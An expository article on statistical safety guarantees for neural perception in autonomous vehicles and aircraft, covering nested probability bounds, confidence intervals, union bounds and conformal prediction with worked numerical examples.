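# Probabilistic safety guarantees for learned perception: what can be claimed from random data

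## What does a safety guarantee for a learned perception component claim?

A car with automatic emergency braking has a camera, a neural network that turns each image into an output such as "obstacle ahead", and a controller that brakes in response. Engineers trained the network on example images instead of writing its rules by hand, and it will occasionally miss an obstacle in plain view. The same is true of aircraft that find the centre of a taxiway by camera and small racing cars that steer by laser scans. A safety guarantee for such a machine is a mathematical statement about how often it can come to harm despite the network's errors. The statement involves probability in two ways, because it concerns how often harm occurs and because it is based on a finite number of recorded examples that were selected by chance.

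### The closed loop

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write such a machine as four equations, which apply at every time step t:

- Sensing: oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ), where eₜ is a random draw from the environment E
- Perception: ŝₜ = h(oₜ)
- Control: uₜ = π(ŝₜ)
- Dynamics: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ)

For the braking car, the state sₜ holds the distance to the obstacle and the car's speed, and eₜ holds everything else that affects the image, such as the light, the rain or the colour of the obstacle. The camera g turns both into an image oₜ, the network h turns the image into an estimate ŝₜ of the state, the controller π turns the estimate into a braking command uₜ, and the physics f turns the state and command into the next state. This is called a closed loop because each estimate affects where the car is when the camera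 takes its next image. A run, or trajectory, is one execution of the loop from start to end. Missing the obstacle in a single image may do no harm if the network detects it a moment later, but a string of misses ends in a crash, so the error rate per image does not by itself determine how often the car crashes.

Peper and colleagues take the controller π and the dynamics f as known, and treat g and h as black boxes. The distribution E is also unknown. The camera is a black box because no formula gives the pixels from the state of a complex scene, which *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) lists as its first challenge. The network counts as a black box even though its manufacturer has every weight and can run it on any image, because nobody has a description of its output across all the images the camera might deliver. In *Scenario-based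 Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues divide the loop at the same place and point out that it behaves randomly even when the controller and dynamics are deterministic, because the sensor readings vary. Taking f as known is also an assumption. A real car's braking distance depends on its tyres and on how wet the road is, and a guarantee about perception does not cover errors in f.

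### Why nobody proves the network itself correct

Formal verification aims to prove with certainty that a system is correct. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a procedure in which a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a mathematically stated property. The verifier then reports whether the property holds, usually with a counterexample if it doesn't. Chip designers use such tools routinely. For learned perception, the first difficulty is stating the property mathematically.

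In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) describe what one would like to prove, which is that the car detects and avoids every pedestrian in any image, whatever the weather or camera angle. Proving this requires defining the set of images that contain a pedestrian. To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers between 0 and 255. Most such grids make no sense as pictures, and no known formula picks out the ones that show a person. A formula that did so without mistakes would itself be a perfect detector, so the network would be unnecessary.

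*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining "pedestrian" by its parts, such as legs, torso, arms and head, but objects that these are no easier to define in terms of pixels. Even the correct classification of handwritten digits is hard to specify formally, according to the thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*. Neural networks are less of an obstacle than image inputs. Researchers have proved safety properties of a neural version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Girard-Satabin and colleagues attribute this success to the system's inputs, which are numbers with a fixed meaning, such as the position of the intruding aircraft.

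Verification tools for image networks mostly prove local robustness, which means that the output stays the same for every image within a small distance of a given image. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) links this focus to the missing definition, since robustness can be stated without describing what the images show. Local robustness is a modest guarantee, because if the network misses a pedestrian in the given image, a robustness proof establishes that it also misses the pedestrian in all the neighbouring images.

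Several groups use a substitute for the missing definition. Girard-Satabin and colleagues use a simulator and count an image as containing a pedestrian if the simulator's settings include one, so the property can be stated over settings instead of pixels. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes defining a stop sign by a second network trained to recognise stop signs. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replace the camera with a small learned image generator and determine whether the system is safe for over 80% of the state space of a braking benchmark in colour. These proofs are about the substitute, and how far they apply to a real road depends on how faithful the simulator, second network or generator is. Akinwande and colleagues state this condition and call the vision-based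 case "largely open".

### What researchers prove instead

Seshia and colleagues recommend writing a specification for the whole machine instead of the network. For example, the requirement that a car keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to state and does not mention the network. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a software toolkit of that name, also specifies the whole system, after calling a formal specification of perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Peper and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop within five seconds whenever there is a pedestrian in the road. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, this is G(pedestrian ⇒ F[0,5] speed = 0), where G means "at all times" and F[0,5] means "at some moment in the next five seconds". Nobody can formally define "pedestrian", but the formula treats it as an entry in the state s, and a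 human annotator or a simulator labels its value for each recorded example.

Evaluating the whole loop can also change how a network is judged. The chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* examines a car that must stop at a crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting and must not stop otherwise. Tuning the network to miss as few pedestrians as possible did not always produce the safer system, because false alarms also violate the requirement.

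The loop still contains two black boxes, sensing and perception. A perception model replaces both with a mathematical description of how the network errs. One form is an error bound. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) write the network's output as the true value plus noise and look for a limit on the noise, for instance that the estimated distance is never more than two metres off. The other form is a table of error probabilities, which Watson and colleagues fill by counting how often each estimate occurs in each state. They count separately for each lighting condition, which matters because TaxiNet, a Boeing network for guiding aircraft along taxiways, estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of a set of bright images and 53.87% of a set of dark ones.

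A perception model is correct if it accurately describes how the network performs. A table that gives an accuracy of 53.87% in the dark is correct if that is the network's true accuracy there, even if such poor performance endangers the aircraft. The table from the bright images describes far better performance, but it is incorrect in the dark. A frequency measured on a finite sample almost always differs slightly from the true probability, so Peper and colleagues record an interval for each probability. Their model is correct when every true probability lies inside its interval.

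When the perception model replaces the black boxes, every part of the loop can be calculated, which gives a conditional safety bound. If the perception model is correct, a run is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

### Two draws, two probabilities

The "if" in that bound depends on data. Somebody collected a random dataset and built the perception model from it, and an unlucky dataset gives a wrong model. Let α be an upper limit on the probability of that. Peper and colleagues then arrive at a nested guarantee, with one probability inside another (its proof takes only a few lines). Writing D for the dataset and τ for a run, it is

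Pr over D [ Pr over τ ( τ is safe ) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the guarantee means that, with probability at least 95% over the draw of the dataset, a run is safe with probability at least 99%.

The dataset is drawn at random once, before the car goes on sale, while a new run is drawn every time somebody drives. If the inner claim is true and a fleet completes 10,000 runs, the expected number of unsafe runs is at most 100. If the dataset was a bad draw, the inner claim may be false for all 10,000 runs, and more driving will not average out the error. The car may still be safe in that case, but the guarantee gives no information about whether it is. Even when the inner claim is true, 1 − β is a lower bound on the probability of a safe run, not a forecast of it. In one simulated task of Peper and colleagues, where an agent steers towards a waypoint whose position it can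 only estimate, the calculated lower bound was 58.37%, but every run succeeded in four batches of 1,000 test runs in an unchanged environment.

The outer probability of 95% describes the procedure that produces the claim. Once the dataset has been collected, the intervals either contain the network's error probabilities or they do not, and the inner claim is either true or false. If 100 teams each collected a fresh dataset in the same way and did the same calculation, each arriving at its own β, then on average at least 95 of them would make a true claim, and no team could tell from its own data whether it was among them. This is the frequentist reading of probability. A Bayesian would start from a prior belief and attach a probability to the claim itself, given the data. Peper and colleagues use the Bayesian reading for a later question, whether the perception model still fits in a new environment,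 so γ, the probability that it does not, is a different kind of probability from α.

The nested form goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*. Valiant asked what it would mean for a machine to learn from examples a skill such as recognising a table, which people have without being able to state the algorithm they use. He illustrates the idea with an urn holding a very large number of marbles of S different types. No sample makes it certain that every type has been seen, but a large enough one ensures, with probability above 99%, that the types seen account for at least 99% of the marbles. Valiant's formula for a sufficient sample size is 2h(S + ln h), where 1/h is both the tolerated chance of failure and the tolerated fraction of marbles whose type was not seen. For ten types and h = 100, this gives about 2,900 draws.

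The leftover 1% refers to the marbles still in the urn, and the 99% refers to the sample. Later writers called this scheme probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that the error is small with high probability over the data. Valiant used a single parameter, h, for both numbers and remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. He allowed any distribution of examples, as long as the examples used for learning and those used for judging the result come from the same one. Peper and colleagues describe their guarantee as being in the style of PAC bounds, but the probability they bound concerns a whole run rather than one further example, and they use data to measure an existing network rather than to learn the rule being judged.

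### Three datasets under one name

That last difference is easy to miss because papers in this field use "training data" for datasets with different purposes. The term ordinarily means the images used to set the network's weights. Peper and colleagues test their method on the mountain car, a toy benchmark in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The network that estimates the car's position from images was already trained, and their theorem does not involve the data used to train it.

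After training, the network's weights stay frozen. Engineers then need held-out data, meaning labelled examples that did not influence the weights, to measure the network's errors and build the perception model. For the mountain car, this data consisted of 100 noisy images at each of 1,008 combinations of position and velocity. Peper and colleagues call this set training data and write it as D^train, although no network is trained on it. α refers to this dataset.

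Validation data come later, from the environment where the machine will work. They determine γ and are used to check whether the finished perception model still fits. In their theorem about new environments, Peper and colleagues call this set "training data" as well, although they write it as D^val. A reader could conclude that the images used to train the network can also be used to certify it, which would be a much stronger claim and would need a separate argument.

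### Independence, confidence intervals and the union bound

Getting from held-out data to α depends mostly on three ideas from elementary statistics. Samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when they all come from the same distribution and none carries information about another. A team that films 100 separate approaches to an obstacle at 300 frames each has 30,000 images but only 100 independent samples, because a network that misses a grey van in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Geng and colleagues therefore draw the starting states of their runs independently and treat the time steps within a run as dependent.

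A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from data by a method with at least 95% coverage, meaning that over repeated samples at least 95% of the ranges it produces contain the true value. If a network misses the obstacle in 3 of 100 independent images, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its true miss rate runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Peper and colleagues use this method because its coverage never falls below the stated level.

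A perception model needs many intervals at once, and any of them might miss. By the union bound, the probability that at least one misses is at most the sum of their individual miss probabilities. If each of 20 intervals misses with probability at most 0.25%, all 20 hold together with probability at least 95%. The bound doesn't require the misses to be independent, so it also applies within a run. Geng and colleagues describe the common practice of allowing each of T time steps an error probability of α/T, but object that this makes the margins too wide to be useful in long runs.

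The sum has to include everything the claim covers. In the mountain-car model, Peper and colleagues sort the network's position errors into 11 bins, and their published algorithm divides α by 11. That is enough for the 11 intervals for one state of the car, but the union bound over all 1,008 states requires dividing by 11,088. Dividing by 11 justifies the 1 − α in their theorem for each state's row of the table separately, while the safety calculation relies on the whole table.

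## How is the chance that the model is correct combined with the conditional safety bound?

A bound α on the chance that the perception model is wrong and a conditional safety bound with its β do not by themselves give a statement about accidents. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that earlier substitutes for the camera and network had either no correctness proof or only a probabilistic one, which gave no probability that the whole system was safe. The theorem behind Peper and colleagues' nested guarantee closes this gap.

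### The theorem and its proof

A perception model has an interval for each error probability, so it describes a family of possible machines, one for each choice of values within the intervals. The model is correct when the real machine belongs to this family. A model checker, a program that calculates worst-case probabilities, finds the machine in the family with the lowest probability of a safe run. If that probability is at least 1 − β, then every machine in the family has a safe run with probability at least 1 − β.

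Peper and colleagues assume that the family contains the real machine (event A) with probability at least 1 − α over the dataset, and that the worst member of the family is safe with probability at least 1 − β. S is the statement "a run of the real machine is safe with probability at least 1 − β". The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose A occurs. The real machine is in the family, so it is at least as safe as the worst member, and S is true. Hence Pr[S | A] = 1.
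2. Suppose A does not occur. Nothing is known about S, so the proof uses the lowest possible value, Pr[S | not A] ≥ 0.
3. By the law of total probability, Pr[S] = Pr[S | A] · Pr[A] + Pr[S | not A] · Pr[not A] ≥ 1 · (1 − α) + 0 = 1 − α.

The last line is the nested guarantee. Step 1 is the main step, and it relies on more than the intervals. The model divides positions and speeds into cells, so a run that is safe in terms of cells must also be safe on the road. A cell that straddles the edge of an obstacle must therefore count as unsafe. The model must also list every cell the car can reach in one time step. If any are missing, the real machine may lie outside the family however many images the team collects, and a value of α computed from the intervals alone does not include this risk.

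### β also depends on the dataset

In the theorem, Peper and colleagues treat β as a given constant. In practice the dataset determines the intervals, and the model checker computes β from those intervals, so a different dataset would have produced a different β. The guarantee should therefore have β(D) inside the outer probability:

Pr over D [ Pr over τ ( τ is safe ) ≥ 1 − β(D) ] ≥ 1 − α.

The same proof applies, because whenever A occurs, the real machine is in the family that the model checker examined, whatever the value of β. The proof doesn't require A and β(D) to be independent.

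The correction matters because measuring a frozen network does not change the network. Suppose a run of the real machine is safe with probability 99.2%, whichever images the team collects. If β were also fixed, say at 0.01, the inner claim would be that 99.2% is at least 99%, which contains nothing random. The outer probability of that claim could only be 0 or 1, so a proof that this probability is at least 95% would make the claim certain, and no finite sample can justify that. β(D) instead varies across repeated datasets, and the guarantee is that it is no lower than the true risk of 0.8% at least 95% of the time. In statistical terms, 1 − β(D) is a lower confidence limit on the probability of a safe run.

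Constants are legitimate inside the brackets when the data help to build the machine. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use the intervals to construct a shield, a program that blocks actions it cannot show to be safe enough given what the network has reported so far. A different dataset gives a different shield and therefore a machine with a different accident rate. Let q be the lowest probability of being acceptable at which the shield still allows an action, and let r be the lowest probability that an acceptable action keeps the machine within its safe states. For a run of H steps, their theorem is

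Pr over D [ Pr ( all H steps are safe ) ≥ (qr)^H ] ≥ 1 − α.

The designer chooses q and H in advance, so the inner bound is a fixed number. It shrinks as the run gets longer because every step adds another chance of harm, while α appears only once because the same model applies at every step. In all four of Scarbro and Mangal's test systems r was 1, and the strictest q they tried was 0.95. For their 20-step version of the TaxiNet taxiing task, these values give a lower bound of 0.95^20, or about 36%, with the outer probability still at 1 − α. They warn that the bound can become vacuous over long runs even when the machine performs well in tests.

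*Perceive With Confidence* (2024) also uses data to adjust the machine, in this case a navigating robot's obstacle detection. With probability 1 − δ over the calibration dataset, the robot is safe in a new environment with probability at least 1 − ε. The second probability is over whole environments, so ε bounds the fraction of environments in which the robot is unsafe, not the risk per image or per hour.

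### From two probabilities to one

It is tempting to ask for a single figure, the probability of an unsafe run when both the dataset and the run are random. For a fixed β, the derivation takes two lines:

Pr(safe) ≥ Pr(A) · Pr(safe | A) ≥ (1 − α)(1 − β)

Pr(unsafe) ≤ 1 − (1 − α)(1 − β) = α + β − αβ

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.0001, the bound on the failure probability is 0.050095, and 99.8% of it comes from α. If engineers improved the car until β was one in a million, the bound would still be slightly above 0.05.

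When β is computed from the data, the product form can fail because A and β(D) may be dependent. For example, a dataset with unusually few errors tends to produce both a wrong model and a low β. The simpler sum still holds, because the probability of an unsafe run is at most 1 if the model is wrong and at most β(D) if it is correct. On average, that probability is therefore at most α plus the mean of β(D).

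When a dataset is used only to measure a machine, an average over datasets nobody collected is of limited interest. A single figure makes more sense in the Bayesian reading, where the doubt about the model is somebody's degree of belief. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, derived the same formula this way, years before anyone applied it to neural networks. They consider an expert who believes with probability 1 − x that a protection system, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, fails on fewer than a fraction y of the occasions when it has to act. The most pessimistic belief that fits this description puts probability 1 − x on a failure rate of exactly y and probability x on a system that always fails, which gives a failure probability of x + y − xy.

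The formula is symmetric in doubt and failure rate, which makes it very demanding. To claim a failure probability of one in 1,000 from an argument for one in 10,000, the expert must be 99.91% confident in that argument. A claim of one in 100,000 requires more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did. An assessor who substitutes α for x also treats a frequentist α as a degree of belief.

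Counting every doubtful case as certain failure gives a pessimistic bound, but a short period of operation without failure lowers it considerably. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0005. Before any operation, the bound on the probability that the next demand fails is 0.010495. It falls to 0.000573 after 50 demands without a failure, and to 0.000504 after 1,000. The early drop is steep because a system that always fails would have failed on the first demand. The bound stays above 0.0005 however long the system runs without failure, unless the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults. The calculation assumes that the demands are representative of real use and that someone notices every failure.

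The α of a nested guarantee does not shrink in this way. If it starts at 0.05, it is still 0.05 after a million kilometres without an accident. To count that driving as evidence, an assessor has to adopt a prior belief and use the Bayesian calculation.

### A wrong model affects every car

Suppose a manufacturer sells 10,000 cars with the same network, certified from the same dataset, and each car makes one run. In the worst case the guarantee allows, there is a 95% probability that the expected number of unsafe runs is 1, and a 5% probability that all 10,000 runs are unsafe. The average, weighted by these probabilities, is about 501 unsafe runs. Someone who treated 0.0501 as each car's separate risk would also expect about 501, but in this worst case no fleet would have close to that number.

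Treating the cars as independent can underestimate the chance of both very safe and very unsafe days. Under this assumption, a day with no unsafe run is practically impossible. If runs are instead independent given that the model is correct, the probability of such a day is at least 0.95 × 0.9999^10,000, or about 35%. Treating the cars as independent also makes it practically impossible for more than 1,000 cars to have an unsafe run on the same day, although the guarantee permits a 5% chance of this.

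Bishop and colleagues make the corresponding point about the probability that a system survives m demands, such as all those in its lifetime. They warn against calculating it by raising one minus their single-demand bound to the power m, because the most pessimistic belief has to be worked out again for m demands. In the simplest case, before any operating experience, that belief gives a survival probability of (1 − x)(1 − y)^m. The doubt x is counted once, and only the effect of the failure rate y compounds with the number of demands.

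### Reporting only the successes

Suppose a regulator certifies a car only if its calculated β(D) is at most 0.01. A certificate is false if the car's true risk exceeds 0.01, which is possible only if the perception model is wrong. The probability that a car receives a false certificate is therefore at most α. But only certified cars reach the public, and among those the share of false certificates can be as high as α divided by the probability of certification. If α = 0.05 and 10% of cars are certified, this limit is 50%.

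Suppose manufacturers submit 100 designs, of which 90 are too dangerous and 10 are safe enough. In the worst case, 5% of the dangerous designs pass, or 4.5 on average. If half of the safe designs also pass, nearly half of the certificates are false. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits how often the whole procedure produces a false claim. A regulator who wants to know how many approved designs are dangerous also needs the number of failed applications, or must demand a much smaller α.

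A team could also choose α to get the β it needs. A smaller α widens the intervals, so the model checker's search includes worse cases and the safety bound falls. Peper and colleagues studied this trade-off for the mountain car by varying α from 0.001 to 0.3. A team could instead raise α until the calculation passes, then report that value as if it had chosen it beforehand. If the team was prepared to go up to 0.3, its procedure ends with a wrong model up to 30% of the time, even though it may report 0.05 on a given occasion. Because the intervals for different α come from the same data and are nested, the team can correct for this by reporting the largest α it was prepared to use.

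Retraining weakens the guarantee more. Suppose a team replaces its network after every failed check and tests the new one on fresh data with α = 0.05. If none of its networks is good enough, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts passes can still reach 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The team can restore the original guarantee by splitting α across the attempts, so that each of 20 planned attempts gets 0.0025. If the team doesn't know how many attempts it will need, it can use 0.025 for the first and halve the value for each later one, since the total never exceeds 0.05.

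Fresh data are essential here because once engineers have improved a network based on the images it failed on, they can no longer use those images as held-out data. Choosing a smaller α does not fix this.

### Dividing α among states and components

Within a single attempt, α must cover all states together, as in the mountain-car table. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) warns that its confidence level applies to each state separately and that a guarantee for whole trajectories needs further theory.

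Scarbro and Mangal add up the error probabilities of the confidence intervals, one for each pair of a true state and a network output. Their TaxiNet model has 16 states and 16 outputs, hence 256 pairs, so splitting an overall α of 0.05 equally allows each interval an error probability of 0.0195%. They note that one may multiply the coverage probabilities instead if the errors are independent, but this would raise the allowance only to 0.0200%. Independence is also hard to defend because all the counts for one state come from the same images, so if one output occurs more often, others must occur less often. A joint confidence region for all outputs in a state could use this dependence.

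Dividing α widens the confidence interval less than one might expect. If a network makes no errors on 1,000 independent images, the upper end of its Clopper–Pearson interval is about 0.37% for an α of 0.05. With α divided by 256, it is about 0.92%, which is two and a half times as high.

The same rule applies to whole components. A car might have one network that detects obstacles, another that estimates the car's position in the lane, and a model of tyre grip based on test drives. The team could allot an α of 0.02 to each network and 0.01 to the grip model. The probability that all three models are correct is then at least 95%, even if the data came from the same drives. If the model checker analyses the complete loop with all three models, it produces a single β for the car. If the team instead calculates the risks of a collision and of leaving the lane separately, it must also add those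 two values of β.

The shares of α need not be equal. It makes sense to give a larger share to a component that has little data or whose interval width has a large effect on β. The team has to choose the shares before it sees the data, for the same reason that it has to fix α beforehand.

### What a regulator, an insurer and an engineer need

The nested form suits a regulator because its two numbers call for different remedies. More held-out data allow a smaller α without making β worse, whereas a dangerous car needs a better network or a more cautious controller. Bishop and colleagues describe a case in which nobody had specified both numbers, at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The reactor's shutdown software originally had to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole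 plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup, and the regulators accepted the weaker figure. At the time, it was not clear how confident the regulators had to be or how they would treat a remaining 1% of doubt, though later tests supported the weaker figure with high confidence.

An insurer of one car needs the expected loss, which can be calculated from a single probability. The bound of 0.0501 would still be a poor basis for a premium, since it would mean charging 5% of the cost of a crash for every run. An insurer of the whole fleet needs the nested form, because the 5% is an upper limit on the chance that thousands of claims arrive together, with no premiums from unaffected cars to pay for them.

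The safety case for a complete vehicle is the documented argument that it is safe enough, and it has to cover the combined risk from perception, brakes, steering and everything else. Bishop and colleagues developed their single bound as a conservative figure for this larger calculation. Engineers can safely add the bound to the failure probabilities of other parts, but they can multiply these figures only if the parts fail independently. If a backup braking function relies on the same perception model, the bound on both failing together is still about 0.05, and squaring it to get 0.0025 would be wrong.

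## How can held-out data bound the chance that the perception model is wrong?

The nested guarantee takes α as given. To obtain it, engineers run the frozen network on n held-out images and record its errors. If the images are independent draws from the conditions the car will meet, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, however the network works. Engineers can then use the data to bound each error rate in a table of error probabilities, or to set the margin for an error bound, for example in metres.

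### When the network makes no errors

A braking car's network detects the obstacle in all n images, and the team wants to rule out an error rate of ε or more per image. If the true rate were that high, the network would get through n independent images without an error with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. Requiring this to be no more than α gives the zero-failure rule:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.001 and α = 0.05, the quotient is −2.9957 / −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the team needs 2,995 images. Reducing α a hundredfold, to 0.0005, raises the number only to 7,598, because n grows with the logarithm of 1/α. Reducing ε tenfold requires about ten times as many images.

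Good networks often fail this test. A network that misses the obstacle in 1 of 2,000 images, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of processing 2,995 images without an error. Even one that misses 1 in 10,000 fails about a quarter of the time. After a failed test, the team needs a formula that allows for errors. It can't replace the image that the network got wrong, or add images until the result looks better, because the calculation assumes that the team fixed n in advance.

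### When the network makes a few errors

The Clopper–Pearson method asks which error rates are compatible with the observed count. If the network makes k errors on n images, the upper limit is the error rate p at which k or fewer errors would have probability exactly α:

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n. The solution is a quantile of a Beta distribution, which is a distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters. If B(q; a, b) is the value below which a Beta(a, b) variable falls with probability q, then

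- the one-sided upper limit is B(1 − α; k + 1, n − k);
- the two-sided interval runs from B(α/2; k, n − k + 1) to B(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k), with a lower end of 0 if k = 0.

With k = 0, the one-sided limit is 1 − α^(1/n), which is the zero-failure rule solved for ε.

If the network misses the obstacle in 3 of 3,000 images, the observed error rate is 0.1% and the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.26%. The two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.02% to 0.29%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 4,740 images if the network makes one error, 6,290 if it makes two and 7,750 if it makes three.

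Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, use these intervals for an obstacle detector in a braking car. They sort the images into bins by distance, calculate an interval for the detection rate in each bin, and divide α by the number of bins. Narrower bins describe the detector in more detail but contain fewer images. If a detector makes no errors on 3,000 images in a single bin, the one-sided limit on its miss rate is 0.1%. If the same images are spread evenly over 30 bins, the limit in each bin is 6.2%.

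Wide bins have a different problem. An interval covers only the average rate in its bin, and a detector does better at the near edge than at the far edge. In a synthetic test, Cleaveland and colleagues found that safety estimates from the intervals alone contained the observed probability of a safe run only when the bins were very narrow. They therefore widen each interval by an estimate of how much the rate changes within the bin. α does not include the risk that this estimate is too small.

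Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler limit. For independent quantities between 0 and 1, the true mean exceeds the observed mean by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to α gives an upper limit on the error rate of

k/n + √( ln(1/α) / (2n) ).

For 3 errors in 3,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 2.3%, nine times the Clopper–Pearson limit. The term it adds to the observed error rate doesn't depend on that rate, so it allows for as much random variation as there would be at a rate of 50%, where counts vary most. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, a team would need about 1.5 million images without an error, compared with 2,995 using Clopper–Pearson. Hoeffding's inequality is therefore a poor way to certify a low error rate, though it is useful for short proofs and for quantities that are not simply right or wrong.

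### Split conformal prediction

A network that estimates a distance is almost never exactly right, so someone has to decide how large a deviation counts as an error. In split conformal prediction, the held-out data determine this. The name refers to splitting the labelled data into one part for training and another, the calibration set, for measuring errors. Papers on the method usually write α for the miss rate per image, which is ε here, and δ for the probability of an unlucky dataset, which is α here. The algorithm has four steps:

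1. For each of the n calibration images, compute the error Sᵢ = |estimated distance − true distance|.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest, S₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ S₍ₙ₎.
3. Compute the rank r = ⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use S₍ᵣ₎ as the margin. If r is greater than n, the margin is infinite.

With 1,000 images and ε = 0.1, the rank is ⌈900.9⌉ = 901. If the 901st smallest error is 1.8 metres, the claim is that the network's next estimate will be within 1.8 metres of the truth with probability at least 90%. With eight images there is no finite margin at this level, and with nine the margin is the largest error. A controller can then treat every distance within the margin of the estimate as possible. *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, by Yang, Pappas and colleagues, uses this approach to steer a simulated small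 racing car by laser scans.

The proof requires only that the n calibration errors and the new error Sₙ₊₁ are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Ignoring ties, the argument is:

1. The new error is equally likely to be the smallest of the n + 1 errors, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest.
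2. It is within the margin S₍ᵣ₎ exactly when it is among the r smallest.
3. The probability of this is r/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − ε because of how r was rounded.

Ties can only raise this probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds that, without ties, the probability exceeds 1 − ε by at most 1/(n + 1). The proof holds for a network of any quality, though a poor network gets a wide margin. The network must be fixed before calibration, so the proof no longer applies if a team compares two networks on the calibration images and keeps the better one.

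### Does the claim hold for the calibration set in hand?

The 90% in this proof is a marginal probability, as Yang and colleagues note, meaning that it is an average over the draw of the calibration set and the new image together. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, object that a marginal claim in effect presumes a fresh calibration set before each new round of use, which hospitals cannot provide. Carmakers have the same problem, because they calibrate once and then sell thousands of cars with the same margin.

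For a given calibration set, the margin is a fixed number, and its coverage is the fraction of all future images on which the error stays within it. Let F(x) be the probability that a new error is at most x, so the coverage is F(S₍ᵣ₎). If the errors are independent and vary continuously, applying F to each of them produces n independent numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The coverage is the r-th smallest of these, and therefore

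coverage ~ Beta(r, n + 1 − r).

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved the equivalent statement in terms of binomial probabilities. The distribution depends only on n and r, so it is the same for every network and camera. Ties tend to increase the coverage.

For 1,000 images at the 90% level, coverage follows Beta(901, 100), with a mean of 90.01% and a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. About one calibration set in twenty gives coverage below 88.4%. About 48% give less than 90%, which matters more for the nested guarantee. If an engineer takes the standard margin and writes into the perception model that this margin covers at least 90% of images, the probability α that the model is wrong is therefore about 0.48. The engineer might have expected an α of 0.05, or of zero, since the conformal theorem holds for any n.

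The shortfall can be large when the calibration set is small. Kladny and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise nine types of tissue in microscope images of the colon, then calibrated it at the 90% level on many separate sets of 10, 50 or 200 images. With sets of 10, average coverage was above 90%, as the theorem guarantees, but coverage was below 85% for 19% of the sets. The Beta distribution predicts almost the same figure, 0.85^10 or 19.7%. Kladny and colleagues report that the shortfall disappeared with sets of 200, although according to the Beta distribution about 1.5% of such sets still fall below 85%.

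The high average does not contradict this. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the gap between the average and the requested coverage, which arises because the rank is rounded up. For 10 images, the average is 10/11, or 90.9%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that, in general, the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, while the distribution's lower tail determines how often a bad calibration set occurs.

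Kladny and colleagues conclude that guarantees for a given calibration set become useful only when the set is very large, which seems too pessimistic for many purposes. With 200 images at the 90% level, 95% of calibration sets give a coverage of at least about 86%, which may well be enough for a warning light. The objection is more serious for a perception model that needs a separate margin for each of many states, because there are then few images for each state and α has to be divided among the states.

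The coverage a team can claim also depends on the formula it uses. The following table gives the coverage that at least 95% of 1,000-image calibration sets reach, for margins set at two nominal levels.

| Method | Nominal 90% | Nominal 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Bernstein-type bound | 87.2% | 97.7% |
| Exact Beta distribution | 88.4% | 98.4% |

The middle row uses a bound from *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025). Its main term, √(2ε(1 − ε) ln(1/α) / n), shrinks with the miss rate, unlike Hoeffding's. At the 99% level, a team would have to allow for a miss rate of 4.9% using Hoeffding's inequality, but only 1.6% using the exact distribution. For one fixed margin, there is no reason to use a bound instead of the exact distribution, which any statistics package can compute. Duchi extends his argument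 to margins that vary with the input, such as wider ones at night, where it is more useful.

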